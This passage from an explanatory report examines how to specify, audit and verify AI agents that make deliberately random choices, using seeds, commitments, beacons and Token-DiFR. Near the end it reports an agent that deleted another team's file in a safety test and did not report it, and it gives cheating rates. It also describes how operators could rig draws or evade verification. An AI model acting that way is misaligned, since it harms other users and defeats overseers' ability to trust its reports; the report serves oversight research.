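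Article 13 covers what a provider must tell the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must give the expected accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and information that helps users interpret the output. A noise level seems to belong there, although the article doesn't mention one. A user who doesn't know that 3% of an agent's choices are random will look for reasons behind those choices. The instructions must also describe any changes in performance that the provider planned before the system's first approval, which would plausibly include scheduled reductions in the noise level.

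Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the system in use. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, and that list does not include seeds or random draws. A provider could therefore log every action an agent took and still leave an investigator unable to tell a random action from a fault.

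None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that later tripled an older system's noise level would have to consider whether that was a significant change.

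The Act therefore does not ban deliberate randomness, but it requires providers to know how well a system performs with the randomness switched on, and to tell users.

### Aircraft and banks

Aviation comes closer to a ban. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines determinism as "the ability to produce a predictable outcome", generally based on earlier operations and data, repeatably and within a specific time.

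A physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise, does not meet that definition, because the same inputs could lead to different outcomes. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed arguably does, because the same seed and inputs always give the same action. An applicant would still have to persuade the FAA of this, because its document is about programs on different processor cores delaying one another, which is incidental rather than deliberate nondeterminism.

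However, the document's treatment of one feature suggests how a random choice might be justified. Some systems move software between cores while running. The guidance doesn't cover this, but it lets an applicant justify it with "robust and proven limitations", such as choosing only among configurations that have already qualified. A random choice among a few actions, each of which has passed its own safety analysis, has a similar structure. The document also has no legal force of its own, since it describes one acceptable way of meeting the regulations.

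The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Learned AI isn't always deterministic, although slides from the FAA (2024) say it "creates deterministic algorithms". A language model with fixed weights still samples its words, so a specification has to state separately whether an agent keeps learning and whether it makes random draws. The roadmap places responsibility on the designer and maintainer unless the law allocates it elsewhere. On that view, a designer is as responsible for a harmful random draw as for any other defect.

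Banks have less guidance to follow, since the US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author once led the regulator of US national banks, proposes a standard document for each deployed agent. The document would contain a claim that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary. The boundary covers how much the agent does without approval, the setting it works in, the classes of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

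Under the proposal, testers would repeat each test because the underlying models are nondeterministic, and record the random settings they used. They would also set minimum results, called floors, before the runs. An agent that fell below a safety floor would get no profile, however good its average.

This suits a deliberately random agent well, except that the profile has no entry for probabilities. It lists each class of action as either permitted or prohibited, so an agent that takes a permitted action 1% of the time gets the same entry as one that takes it half the time. The test results might show the difference. A software change that can alter an agent's tested behaviour would ordinarily void the profile, and a change in noise level should too.

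### What a specification has to fix

The bots in Shirado and Christakis's colouring game show what a fuller specification would contain. The entries for ties, the source of the random numbers and the log are suggestions, and the other entries follow the experiment.

| What to fix | Entry for the colour bot with 10% noise |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Show green, orange or purple; one decision every 1.5 seconds |
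| Probabilities | 10%: any of the three colours, equally likely; 90%: the greedy rule |
| Ties under the greedy rule | Keep the current colour if it is among the best; otherwise toss a coin |
| Shared or independent draws | A separate draw for each bot and each decision |
| Trigger | Every decision, whether or not the bot has a clash |
| Stopping | When no clashes remain anywhere, or after five minutes |
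| Source of the random number | A generator on the game server, with a new seed for each bot and game |
| Log | Time, neighbours' colours, number drawn, rule applied, colour shown |

The phrase "10% noise" leaves most of this unspecified. It could mean that the bot ignores its greedy rule in 10% of decisions, as in the experiment, or that it changes colour at random in 10% of them, which would take a noise level of 15%. Readers also need the decision rate to work out how often the bot acts at random. At one decision every 1.5 seconds, it makes a random pick about every 15 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to two decisions a second, it will make one about every five seconds at the same noise level.

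Assigning each outcome a range of numbers removes the first ambiguity. A draw below 1/30 could mean green, from 1/30 to 2/30 orange, and from 2/30 to 3/30 purple. Any higher draw would mean following the greedy rule. A draw of 0.05 would then mean orange, and anyone with the log could confirm it.

Ties are easy to forget. If a green bot has two green neighbours, one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour, the greedy rule can't choose between orange and purple. Using a coin toss to break the tie is a random choice outside the 10%, so it needs its own draw and its own log entry.

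A single bot's record doesn't show whether its random draws are independent of the other bots' draws. Suppose all three bots decide at the same moments. With separate draws, all three act at random together in one decision in 1,000, or about once in five full games. If they share a seed, this happens in one decision in ten, or about 20 times a game, which makes the game much rougher for the people around them.

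A specification should also include the acceptable range for the number of random picks. In a full game of 200 decisions, a bot that follows the table makes 20 random picks on average, and between 12 and 28 in about 95% of games. One game outside that range means little, but several in a row would mean the bot or its generator needs attention.

Two of the entries, the permitted actions and when to stop, depend heavily on the task. Hsu and colleagues' scale of twelve action classes is a useful starting point for choosing the permitted actions, because it ranks the classes largely by how easily the actions can be reversed. A designer might allow random choices among drafts or recommendations, but never among payments. An agent with a continuing task may rely on an outside signal to stop, so the designer has to decide what happens if that signal is lost. The safer default is for the noise to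 switch off unless a server keeps renewing it.

### Calculating whether the group will succeed

Users care about what the group achieves, which designers can predict from the specification of each agent's behaviour using probabilistic model checking. The designer lists the states the system can be in and the probability of each move between them, then writes a requirement such as "solved within 60 steps with probability at least 0.95". PRISM, a widely used model checker, can calculate this probability from the model, whereas testing can only estimate it from a sample of runs.

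In the example of the two university departments, the timetable is *stuck* when both classes are on Monday, *split* when they are on different days, and *solved* when both are on Thursday. At each step, a randomly chosen office reconsiders its day with a noise level of 10%, so it departs from the greedy rule 5% of the time.

- From *stuck*, the office moves with probability 0.05, which splits the timetable. Otherwise nothing changes.
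- From *split*, the turn is equally likely to go to either office. Under the greedy rule, the office on Monday follows to Thursday and the office on Thursday goes back. Allowing for noise, the timetable becomes solved with probability 0.475, becomes stuck with probability 0.475, and otherwise stays split.
- From *solved*, nothing changes, because the server has switched off the noise.

| After | Stuck | Split | Solved |
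|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.926 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 60 steps | 0.222 | 0.012 | 0.766 |

Each row follows from the one before. For instance, the 0.024 after two steps is the 0.050 chance that the timetable was split after one step, multiplied by 0.475. After 60 steps the probability of success is 0.766, so the design fails the requirement.

Raising the noise to 22% would bring the probability to 0.956, which is enough. The designer could instead leave the noise at 10% and always give the next turn to the office that did not make the last change, so that Chemistry gets a chance to follow before Biology can go back. This would bring the probability to 0.951, which just meets the requirement without more random moves.

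Model checkers can also search for the worst case over anything the designer doesn't control, such as the order of turns. If the office that had just moved always got the next turn, the other could never follow, and the departments would not solve the timetable at any noise level.

In the same model, much depends on the stopping rule. If the noise stays on after success, the offices will sometimes leave the good timetable too. In the long run they spend 47.5% of the time with both classes on Thursday and 47.5% with both on Monday. The two shares stay equal when the noise level changes, because a random move is exactly as likely to break up the good arrangement as the bad one.

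Model checking has two serious limits. The first is the number of states to check. Twenty players with three colours have about 3.5 billion possible colourings, even before the model includes what the players remember. The second is that the results depend on the accuracy of the probabilities in the model. A designer knows these for a coded bot but has to guess them for people, and a language model's probabilities change with every word of its prompt. For mixed groups, model checking is therefore better at finding flaws in a design than at certifying that it works.

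### Removing dangerous actions before the draw

Some actions should never happen, and giving them a small probability doesn't rule them out. An agent with a 0.1% chance of deleting a shared file at each decision has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 1,000 decisions.

A shield is separate code that runs before the generator draws. It removes from the list any action that would break a safety rule or make breaking one later unavoidable. It then adjusts the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

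At temperature 1.0, the customer-service agent has a probability of 0.637 of looking up the order, 0.202 of passing the case to a human, 0.142 of asking a question and 0.019 of refusing. If the firm forbids the agent to refuse a customer by itself, the shield removes that option and divides the other probabilities by 0.981, which gives 0.649, 0.206 and 0.145. It could instead add the whole 0.019 to the probability of passing the case to a human, which is more cautious. The specification has to include the method used, because an overseer who counts the agent's choices needs to know what frequencies to expect.

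Similar ideas appear in aviation and finance. The FAA document describes a "safety net" of independent protections for cases where designers assume part of a system will misbehave. Hsu and colleagues want companies that build many agents on one platform to make forbidden actions "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

A shield can also remove the benefit of randomness if its designer defines "unsafe" carelessly. For example, a rule against adding clashes would block every move that could free the two departments, because the first move always makes the timetable worse. The shield should block moves that do lasting harm but allow temporary losses.

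A separate shield for each agent is not enough for a group. Suppose a company has two servers, and two agents are each allowed to restart a different one. Either restart is safe alone, but together they leave no server running. If each agent independently restarts its server on 10% of occasions, both servers will be down on 1% of occasions. The shield has to check both agents' choices together, or let only one agent restart a server at a time.

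### Language models as dice

One simple way to randomize an agent's choices is to put the odds in a language model's prompt and let the model choose. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) tested five models this way. One task was to flip a coin that should land heads 30% of the time. Another was to pick one of nine words, with one word to be chosen 36% of the time and the others 8% each. The paper collected ten sets of 100 answers for each task.

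They scored each set by its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the stated odds, which Rabanser and colleagues also use to compare action frequencies. The table shows the scores multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. Even a good generator doesn't score zero, because 100 draws rarely match the odds exactly.

| | 30/70 coin, asked directly | 30/70 coin, with a random string | Nine words, asked directly | Nine words, with a random string |
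|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

GPT-4o got the same coin score in all ten sets, exactly the score for answering "tails" every time. It was asked for 30% heads and gave none in 1,000 answers. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of the five, but a coin that landed tails 96% of the time would score about the same. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1.0, so the software was drawing each token at random, but it used the model's own probabilities, which were far from the ones in the prompt.

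With a fair coin the models did much better, and two of them came close to the generator. A developer who tested only a fair coin could easily conclude that the model was good at choosing at random. Misaki and Akiba cite consistent earlier work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who found that models are better at recognising probabilities than at sampling from them.

The "random string" columns show the results of Misaki and Akiba's own method, which uses a prompt to make the model write a random string first and then calculate its choice from it. Suppose the model writes "k7Q". The standard computer codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 2 mean heads and the rest mean tails, the answer is tails.

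The characters don't have to be very random themselves, because adding them up evens out their biases. If each code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is even with probability

½(1 + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.50005

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result, and another that allows each character to depend on the ones before it, provided the model uses a suitable formula to turn the string into a choice.

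The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors. DeepSeek-R1 played matches of 100 games against ten strong programs that could see both players' past moves. With the string, it roughly broke even. When prompted only to choose randomly, it lost because the programs found patterns in its moves.

The string is a clever fix, but the model still has to do the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba report that small models often get it wrong, and that a model may take a shortcut, such as using only the first character. In the table, scores with a random string range from about as good as a generator's to nearly seven times worse. Copies that write the same string will also make the same choice, which brings back the problem of identical agents.

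The researchers also gave DeepSeek-R1 a new random string from outside for each choice. It did better than when asked directly, but with uneven odds it did worse than with strings of its own. This is an argument against leaving the calculation to the model, not for letting it make the draw, since in both cases the model had to turn the string into a choice. In the server experiment, even the much newer GPT-6 Luna didn't apply a simple cut-off exactly.

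It is better for ordinary code to draw the number, look up the action and carry it out. The language model can list the options and judge which looks best. The code then applies the stated odds, which stay the same when the company upgrades the model. It also logs a number that an auditor can check later, whereas a string the model made up is no evidence of how the model arrived at it. Misaki and Akiba accept that a random number generator is a plausible alternative when the options are fixed. They see more need for the string in open-ended work such as writing stories, where nobody can list the options in advance.

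### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that scheduled road checkpoints into the airport and dog patrols in its terminals at random, using computed odds. People who draw up such schedules by hand tend to fall into patterns that an attacker can learn by watching for long enough.

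Choosing evenly at random doesn't work well either, because some targets matter more than others. Suppose there is one patrol for two terminals, and a successful attack would do 3 units of damage at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. An attack succeeds only where the patrol is absent.

| Patrol plan | Expected loss if the attacker picks A | Expected loss if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 1 |
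| Fair coin each morning | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| At A on three mornings in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An attacker who knows the plan will choose the larger number in each row. The fair coin is therefore worse than no randomness at all, and the last plan is the best available. To find it, let *q* be the probability that the patrol is at A, and make the two targets equally attractive:

3(1 − *q*) = *q*, so *q* = 0.75

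ARMOR solved a much larger version of this problem, with many possible schedules and several types of attacker. Because its calculations assumed that attackers already knew the odds, the police could have published those odds without weakening the patrols, as long as they kept each day's schedule secret. In the example, an attacker who reads "75% at A" still can't do better than 0.75. This depends on the estimates of what each target is worth to both the attacker and the airport. A year without attacks can't show that the odds were right, since nobody can count the attacks that the patrols deterred.

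Police officers could override the program's schedule by forcing a checkpoint at a particular time or forbidding one, for example when staff were needed elsewhere. Such changes are reasonable, but they alter the odds. If an officer sends the patrol to terminal A every Monday, terminal B is unguarded every Monday, whatever the program calculated. Anyone specifying a random agent therefore has to state who may override a draw, and the log has to record each override.

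## Checking that each random choice was honest

Any action that a specification allows, even rarely, could have come from an honest draw. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result is improper, because one honest toss in 100 lands tails. To judge a single random choice, an overseer needs evidence of how the agent made it, and the designer has to arrange for that evidence before the agent starts work.

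### Replaying a draw from its seed

A seed fixes every draw that follows from it, so recording one seed per bot is enough to repeat all the random choices in a colouring game. Without a seed, an auditor would have to recreate everything that could have influenced the program, including the clock and whatever else was running on the same computer. Kroll and colleagues call this approach unwieldy.

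Suppose the log shows that a bot turned orange at decision 57 because it drew 0.048. The auditor reruns the generator from the recorded seed. If the generator gives 0.048 at that decision, the log is consistent with the seed. If it gives 0.62, the bot should have followed its greedy rule, so either the bot or the log is wrong.

### Trying seeds until one suits

A replay confirms that the draws follow from the seed, but not that anyone chose the seed fairly. A supplier demonstrating its bots to a customer could simulate thousands of games and keep the seed with which the bots did best, and every draw would still pass the replay test. If a bot had a 1 in 30 chance of turning purple each time, about one seed in 27,000 would turn it purple at three particular moments the supplier wanted. Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine tumbling numbered balls yields only a few results an hour, while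 a computer can try thousands or millions in minutes.

Insiders have cheated lotteries. Kroll and colleagues cite the US game Hot Lotto, where a court convicted an employee of the association that ran the game. The employee had installed software on the computer that controlled the draw, and used the information it gathered to buy winning tickets.

Unexplained seeds can also damage trust in a process that was probably honest. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in digital signatures. Each curve came with a seed, which was converted into one of the curve's parameters by a hash function, a function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Because of the hash function,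 the NSA could not choose a parameter directly, but it could still have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness.

Most specialists trusted the curves anyway, but the suspicion lasted until October 2026, when Claude traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rewriting the procedure to check the answer. The seed for the curve P-256, for instance, was the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options, far fewer than the roughly 10²¹ needed for the attack that critics had described. About half the valid seeds went unpublished, and nobody knows why.

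The clock is a poor source of seeds for an agent. An operator who dislikes one seed can wait a second for another, and anyone who knows the day the program started has only 86,400 seeds to try.

### Committing to a seed in advance

An operator can rule out this kind of selection by publishing a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the secret seed. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope, because nobody can read what is inside and the operator can't change it. The full procedure for a colouring bot has six steps:

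1. The operator picks a long secret seed at random and writes down the bot's specification, its name and the number of the game.
2. The operator publishes a fingerprint of all this and names a public random value, due at a stated time in the future, that the bot will also use.
3. The public random value appears.
4. At each decision, the bot's code feeds the secret seed, the public value, the bot's name and the number of the decision into a hash function. It converts the output into a number between 0 and 1.
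5. The code looks up that number in the specification, carries out the action and logs it.
6. After the game, the operator reveals the seed. Anyone can check it against the fingerprint and then recompute every draw.

Under the ranges set out earlier for a bot with 10% noise, a draw between 1/30 and 2/30 means orange, and one above 0.1 means the greedy rule. Suppose that at decision 57 the hash output begins with 0c3a91f2. These are base-16 digits, and in ordinary notation they stand for 205,165,042. There are 4,294,967,296 possible values for eight such digits, so the draw is

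205,165,042 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.0478

That draw falls between 0.0333 and 0.0667, so the bot turns orange whatever colours its neighbours are showing. If the output at decision 58 begins with e51b07c4, the draw is about 0.895 and the bot follows its greedy rule. To claim later that decision 57 came out purple, an operator would need to find a different seed with the same fingerprint, which is practically impossible.

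Leaving out any one ingredient causes a problem:

| Left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint published in advance | The operator waits for the public value, then tries seeds until the draws suit |
| Public random value | The operator tries seeds before publishing the fingerprint |
| Secret seed | Anyone can calculate all the draws as soon as the public value appears |
| Bot's name | Bots that share a seed draw the same numbers |
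| Decision number | The bot draws the same number at every decision |

The secret seed has to be long. If it had only four digits, anyone could guess the other details, compute all 10,000 possible fingerprints and find the one that matched. A coin toss to break a tie also needs its own label, such as "57, tie". Otherwise the bot would break the tie with the number it had already used to decide whether to act at random.

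A commitment can't force the operator to open it, and an operator who dislikes the result might claim to have lost the seed. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight authority could then punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing contents, much as courts do with destroyed evidence.

### Public randomness beacons

The public value in step 3 can come from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random number on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon called drand, in which a network of computers jointly produces a value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or steer the value unless a set number of the computers collude. The colouring bots decide every 1.5 seconds, so drand is too slow to supply each draw, but one value at the start of the game is enough.

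People also have to trust the beacon. NIST runs one, but Kroll and colleagues note that it has attracted some distrust because NIST had standardised a random number generator that very likely had an NSA back door. They suggest mixing values from several sources, so that the result is random as long as at least one source is.

When several parties contribute to a random choice, each must fix its contribution before seeing the others. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network of computers that run a language model and check one another's work. Each computer posts a fingerprint of its intermediate results, and a hash of all the fingerprints then determines which results get checked. The paper argues that no participant can predict the selection when it posts its fingerprint. But if the fingerprints are visible as they arrive, the last computer to post can try many slightly different false results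 and submit one that will escape the check. Adding a beacon value published after the last fingerprint would remove that advantage.

### Preventing repeated commitments

An operator can also cheat by making several commitments, waiting for the beacon and showing only the commitment that gives the best draws. Karamuk and colleagues calculate how much this helps someone who has to reveal a random tenth of a private dataset. If ten of 1,000 items are flawed, a single honest sample misses all ten 35% of the time. With five hidden attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses all ten is 88%.

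Their remedy is to agree on one name for the audit beforehand and register the commitment under it with several independent servers. Each server rejects a second commitment under the same name, and any commitment that doesn't arrive before the beacon value. After the draw, the auditor queries the servers directly for what they hold under that name. This prevents the data holder from abandoning a bad draw and blaming a broken connection, as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

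The rule is strict, because a genuine failure at one server fails the audit. Timing can cause such failures. In one set of trials with drand, only 39 of 70 commitments were accepted by all three servers. An operator preparing a colouring game can avoid most of these failures by naming a beacon value due in an hour rather than in six seconds.

Each new name gives the operator another chance at a favourable result, so someone other than the operator has to control the names too. In a demonstration of colouring bots, for example, the customer could number the games in advance and count any game with a missing seed as a loss.

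### A lottery that outsiders could check

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers 50,000 immigrants a year the right to live in the United States. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people. This suspicion can endanger winners, who may face reprisals at home as supposed collaborators with the US government.

Publishing the lottery's code would not be enough to show that the draw was honest. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran the code on the same applications would get different winners. Publishing the applications would also expose applicants who want to keep theirs private.

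In the proposed redesign, the State Department commits to its code and to the applications, and outsiders contribute to the seed. The department then publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that running the committed code on the committed applications produces the announced winners, and it reveals nothing else. An applicant could then verify the lottery without seeing anyone else's application.

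The proof doesn't show that every application came from a real person. An official could add invented applicants and give any places they won to friends. Excluding invented applicants requires additional methods, such as those used in secure electronic voting.

### When the reveal has to wait

Unlike colouring bots, a security check needs to keep its draws secret. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how the US airport security agency could choose travellers to search. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency commits to a secret number, then rolls dice in public and adds the result to the secret number to make the day's key. The key and a traveller's name determine whether that traveller gets searched. At the end of the day, the agency reveals its secret number, and travellers can check that the agency followed the rule in their case.

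If the agency revealed the number in the morning, a smuggler could work out which members of a gang would get through and give the bag to one of them. The delay doesn't protect against corrupt staff, because anyone who knows the key can make the same calculation.

Waiting until the end of the day to reveal the key works when each day has its own key. If a whole month of patrols depends on one seed, revealing it after the first day would expose all the remaining patrols. A verifiable random function avoids this by letting an operator prove one draw without revealing the others. The operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each input, such as a date, the secret key produces exactly one output and a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to confirm that output, but can't calculate the output for the next date. An overseer could check Monday's patrol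 on Monday night while Tuesday's stayed secret.

The operator, however, can calculate outputs ahead of time because, as Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, publishing the public key fixes the function completely. An operator who can influence the input, or collude with whoever chooses it, can try many inputs and use the most favourable one. Including each morning's beacon value in the input removes most of this freedom and also prevents the operator from leaking Tuesday's patrol on Monday.

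Yeoh and colleagues propose replacing the fixed function with fresh output from a quantum computer, which outsiders can verify. Someone could still run the process several times and present the result they like best, so the proposal requires the verifier to take the first result after a stated time. For most agents, a committed seed and a beacon are a much simpler choice.

### Seeded noise in language models

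These methods also work for a language model, as long as its random draws come from a known seed. In an earlier example, the program picked the next token by comparing one random number with a row of ranges. Most modern programs for running language models get the same probabilities by Gumbel-max sampling, which is faster on graphics chips. They add separate random noise to each token's log-probability and take the token with the largest total. At temperature 1, they can use the model's scores instead, because the scores differ from the log-probabilities by the same amount for every token.

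The noise is −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The table uses the customer-service agent's four scores and invented random numbers.

| Next step | Score | Random number | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| Pass to a human | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.50 | **2.85** |
| Ask a question | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Refuse | −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

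The agent passes the case to a human, even though looking up the order had the highest score. Over many sets of random numbers, the agent chooses each step exactly as often as its probability, so it passes the case to a human 20.2% of the time. At other temperatures, the program multiplies the noise by the temperature before adding it to the scores. At a temperature of 0.5, the same random numbers would make the agent look up the order, and at zero there is no noise.

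The same seed always gives the same noise. Anyone who can reproduce the scores can therefore tell which token the model should have chosen.

### Token-DiFR

Reproducing the scores exactly is difficult, because tiny rounding differences between machines change them slightly. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test called Token-DiFR that allows for this:

1. The provider hands over the prompt, the text that the model wrote and the seed.
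2. A verifier runs the prompt and text through a trusted copy of the model. This is faster than writing the text afresh, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the seeded noise to its own scores and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The divergence is that total minus the total for the token the provider actually used. If the two tokens match, it is zero.
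5. The verifier limits extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens and compares the average with the results of runs known to be honest.

In the example, the divergence at that point would be zero if the provider's output was to pass the case to a human, and 2.85 − 1.51, or 1.34, if it was to ask a question instead. A rounding error of a few hundredths can't explain a gap that large. Such an error could change the choice only if the two highest totals were almost equal, and then the divergence would be tiny. In the researchers' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

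The table shows how well the test detected four faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the study's three models. Each figure is the probability that a faulty batch of text gets a higher divergence than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A 4-bit model stores its numbers with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The 8-bit fault reduces precision only in the model's working memory of the text.

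| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Karvonen and colleagues report near-perfect detection of the 4-bit model within 300 tokens. A verifier who can accept a false-alarm rate of only 1% needs about 1,000 tokens for this model. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the researchers counted several kinds of chip and setup as honest, which widened the range of acceptable divergence. A verifier using the same setup as the provider could detect even that change with a few thousand tokens.

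One of the simulated faults closely resembles an undeclared noise level. On 1% of tokens, the software picked with equal probability from the two most likely tokens in one version, and from the 32 most likely in another. Token-DiFR detected both versions in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the Qwen model, the average divergence did not reveal the two-token version, but a score that counted only rare, large divergences detected it reliably in 10,000 tokens. A verifier looking for occasional misconduct should therefore not rely on the average alone.

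The shared seed makes the test hard to evade. When the researchers ran a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, a simpler check based only on the words' probabilities missed the fault, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

The verifier needs the model's weights, the provider's sampling method and the seed. Customers can't run this test on a closed model, but its owner can, and so could an auditor the owner trusted with the weights. At temperature zero there is no noise to reproduce, so anyone can test a provider of an openly available model without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way. One closely matched their reference copy, and another matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged further, but at least two were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider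 could cheat by running the proper model only at temperature zero, where it expects tests.

Token-DiFR checks the text against the seed but doesn't check who chose the seed. A provider that could choose the seed might generate 100 replies and deliver the one it liked best, with a seed that passes the test. The customer should therefore supply the seed, or the provider should derive it from a commitment and a beacon value. The conference version of *DiFR* notes that a verifier can also check any past request if the seeds are logged.

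### What the checks leave out

A log can omit actions even if every numbered draw is present and valid. If someone deletes decision 58, there will be a gap in the numbering, but an action that never had a number leaves no gap. Kroll and colleagues also warn that people can rewrite logs like any other file. Publishing a fingerprint of the log every day would protect against later changes, but not against false entries made that day. The overseer needs a second record that the agent can't alter, such as the game server's list of colour changes.

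Comparing the two records by hand takes time, so an auditor may check only a random sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that checking 10% of entries will catch at least one of 50 false ones more than 99% of the time. If only one entry is false, the same check has a 90% chance of missing it.

The agent may also control when it acts. Suppose an agent sends a random 10% of refund requests to a human reviewer and takes its draws in numbered order. If the operator knows that draw 58 means "no review", they can put a friend's request 58th. Kroll and colleagues call this shopping for random values. The operator can prevent it by fixing the order of the requests before choosing the seed, or by deriving each draw from the request's own number rather than its place in the queue. The second method requires someone outside the operator's control to assign those numbers. Neither method stops the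 operator from delaying a request or leaving it out.

An honest draw can also come from a bad policy. A commitment proves that the operator used the specified odds, even if those odds gave a harmful action a 3% chance. Kroll and colleagues call the consistent use of announced rules procedural regularity, and they stress that it doesn't make the rules good. Checking the draws also doesn't explain the other 90% of an agent's decisions, where it follows its usual rule, which may depend on a language model's judgement of which option looks best.

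Finally, detailed logs can expose the people an agent deals with, because a log of refund requests, unlike a list of colours, contains names and complaints. An operator can publish a separate fingerprint for each entry and later reveal only the disputed entries. The operator must add secret random text to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess a short entry such as "request 4417 refused" and confirm the guess by hashing it themselves. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal less, but they are slow for language models. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. An auditor who uses Token-DiFR instead of these proofs must see the whole prompt, including whatever the customer wrote.

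## How randomness can hide misbehaviour

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The testers counted this as cheating. If the agent's specification had allowed it to delete a random file whenever it had no better idea, its operator could have blamed the deletion on chance, and nobody could have disproved that from the deletion alone.

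Randomness can hide misbehaviour by allowing a harmful act to be excused as chance. A harmful act can also be so rare that testers never see it, and an insider can rig the draws to favour someone.

Language models may misbehave at low rates even without deliberate randomness, but adding it makes the misbehaviour harder to notice. If an agent always follows a simple greedy rule, any departure from the rule is easy to notice. But if it picks at random in 10% of its decisions and misbehaves in 0.1%, a reviewer of 10,000 decisions has to find ten harmful acts among about 1,000 random picks.

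Chance is most useful as an excuse for an agent that misbehaves only once or twice, because the excuse becomes less plausible with repetition. If a specification gives an act a 1% chance, an overseer should expect one occurrence in 100 decisions. Ten occurrences in 100 decisions would happen by luck less than once in ten million times.

### Acts too rare to show up in a test

If an agent misbehaves with probability *q* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* runs is

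1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives some realistic values for *q*. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows what some of those rates mean for a tester. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal's report on the tracker.

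| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of seeing none in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 | 33% |
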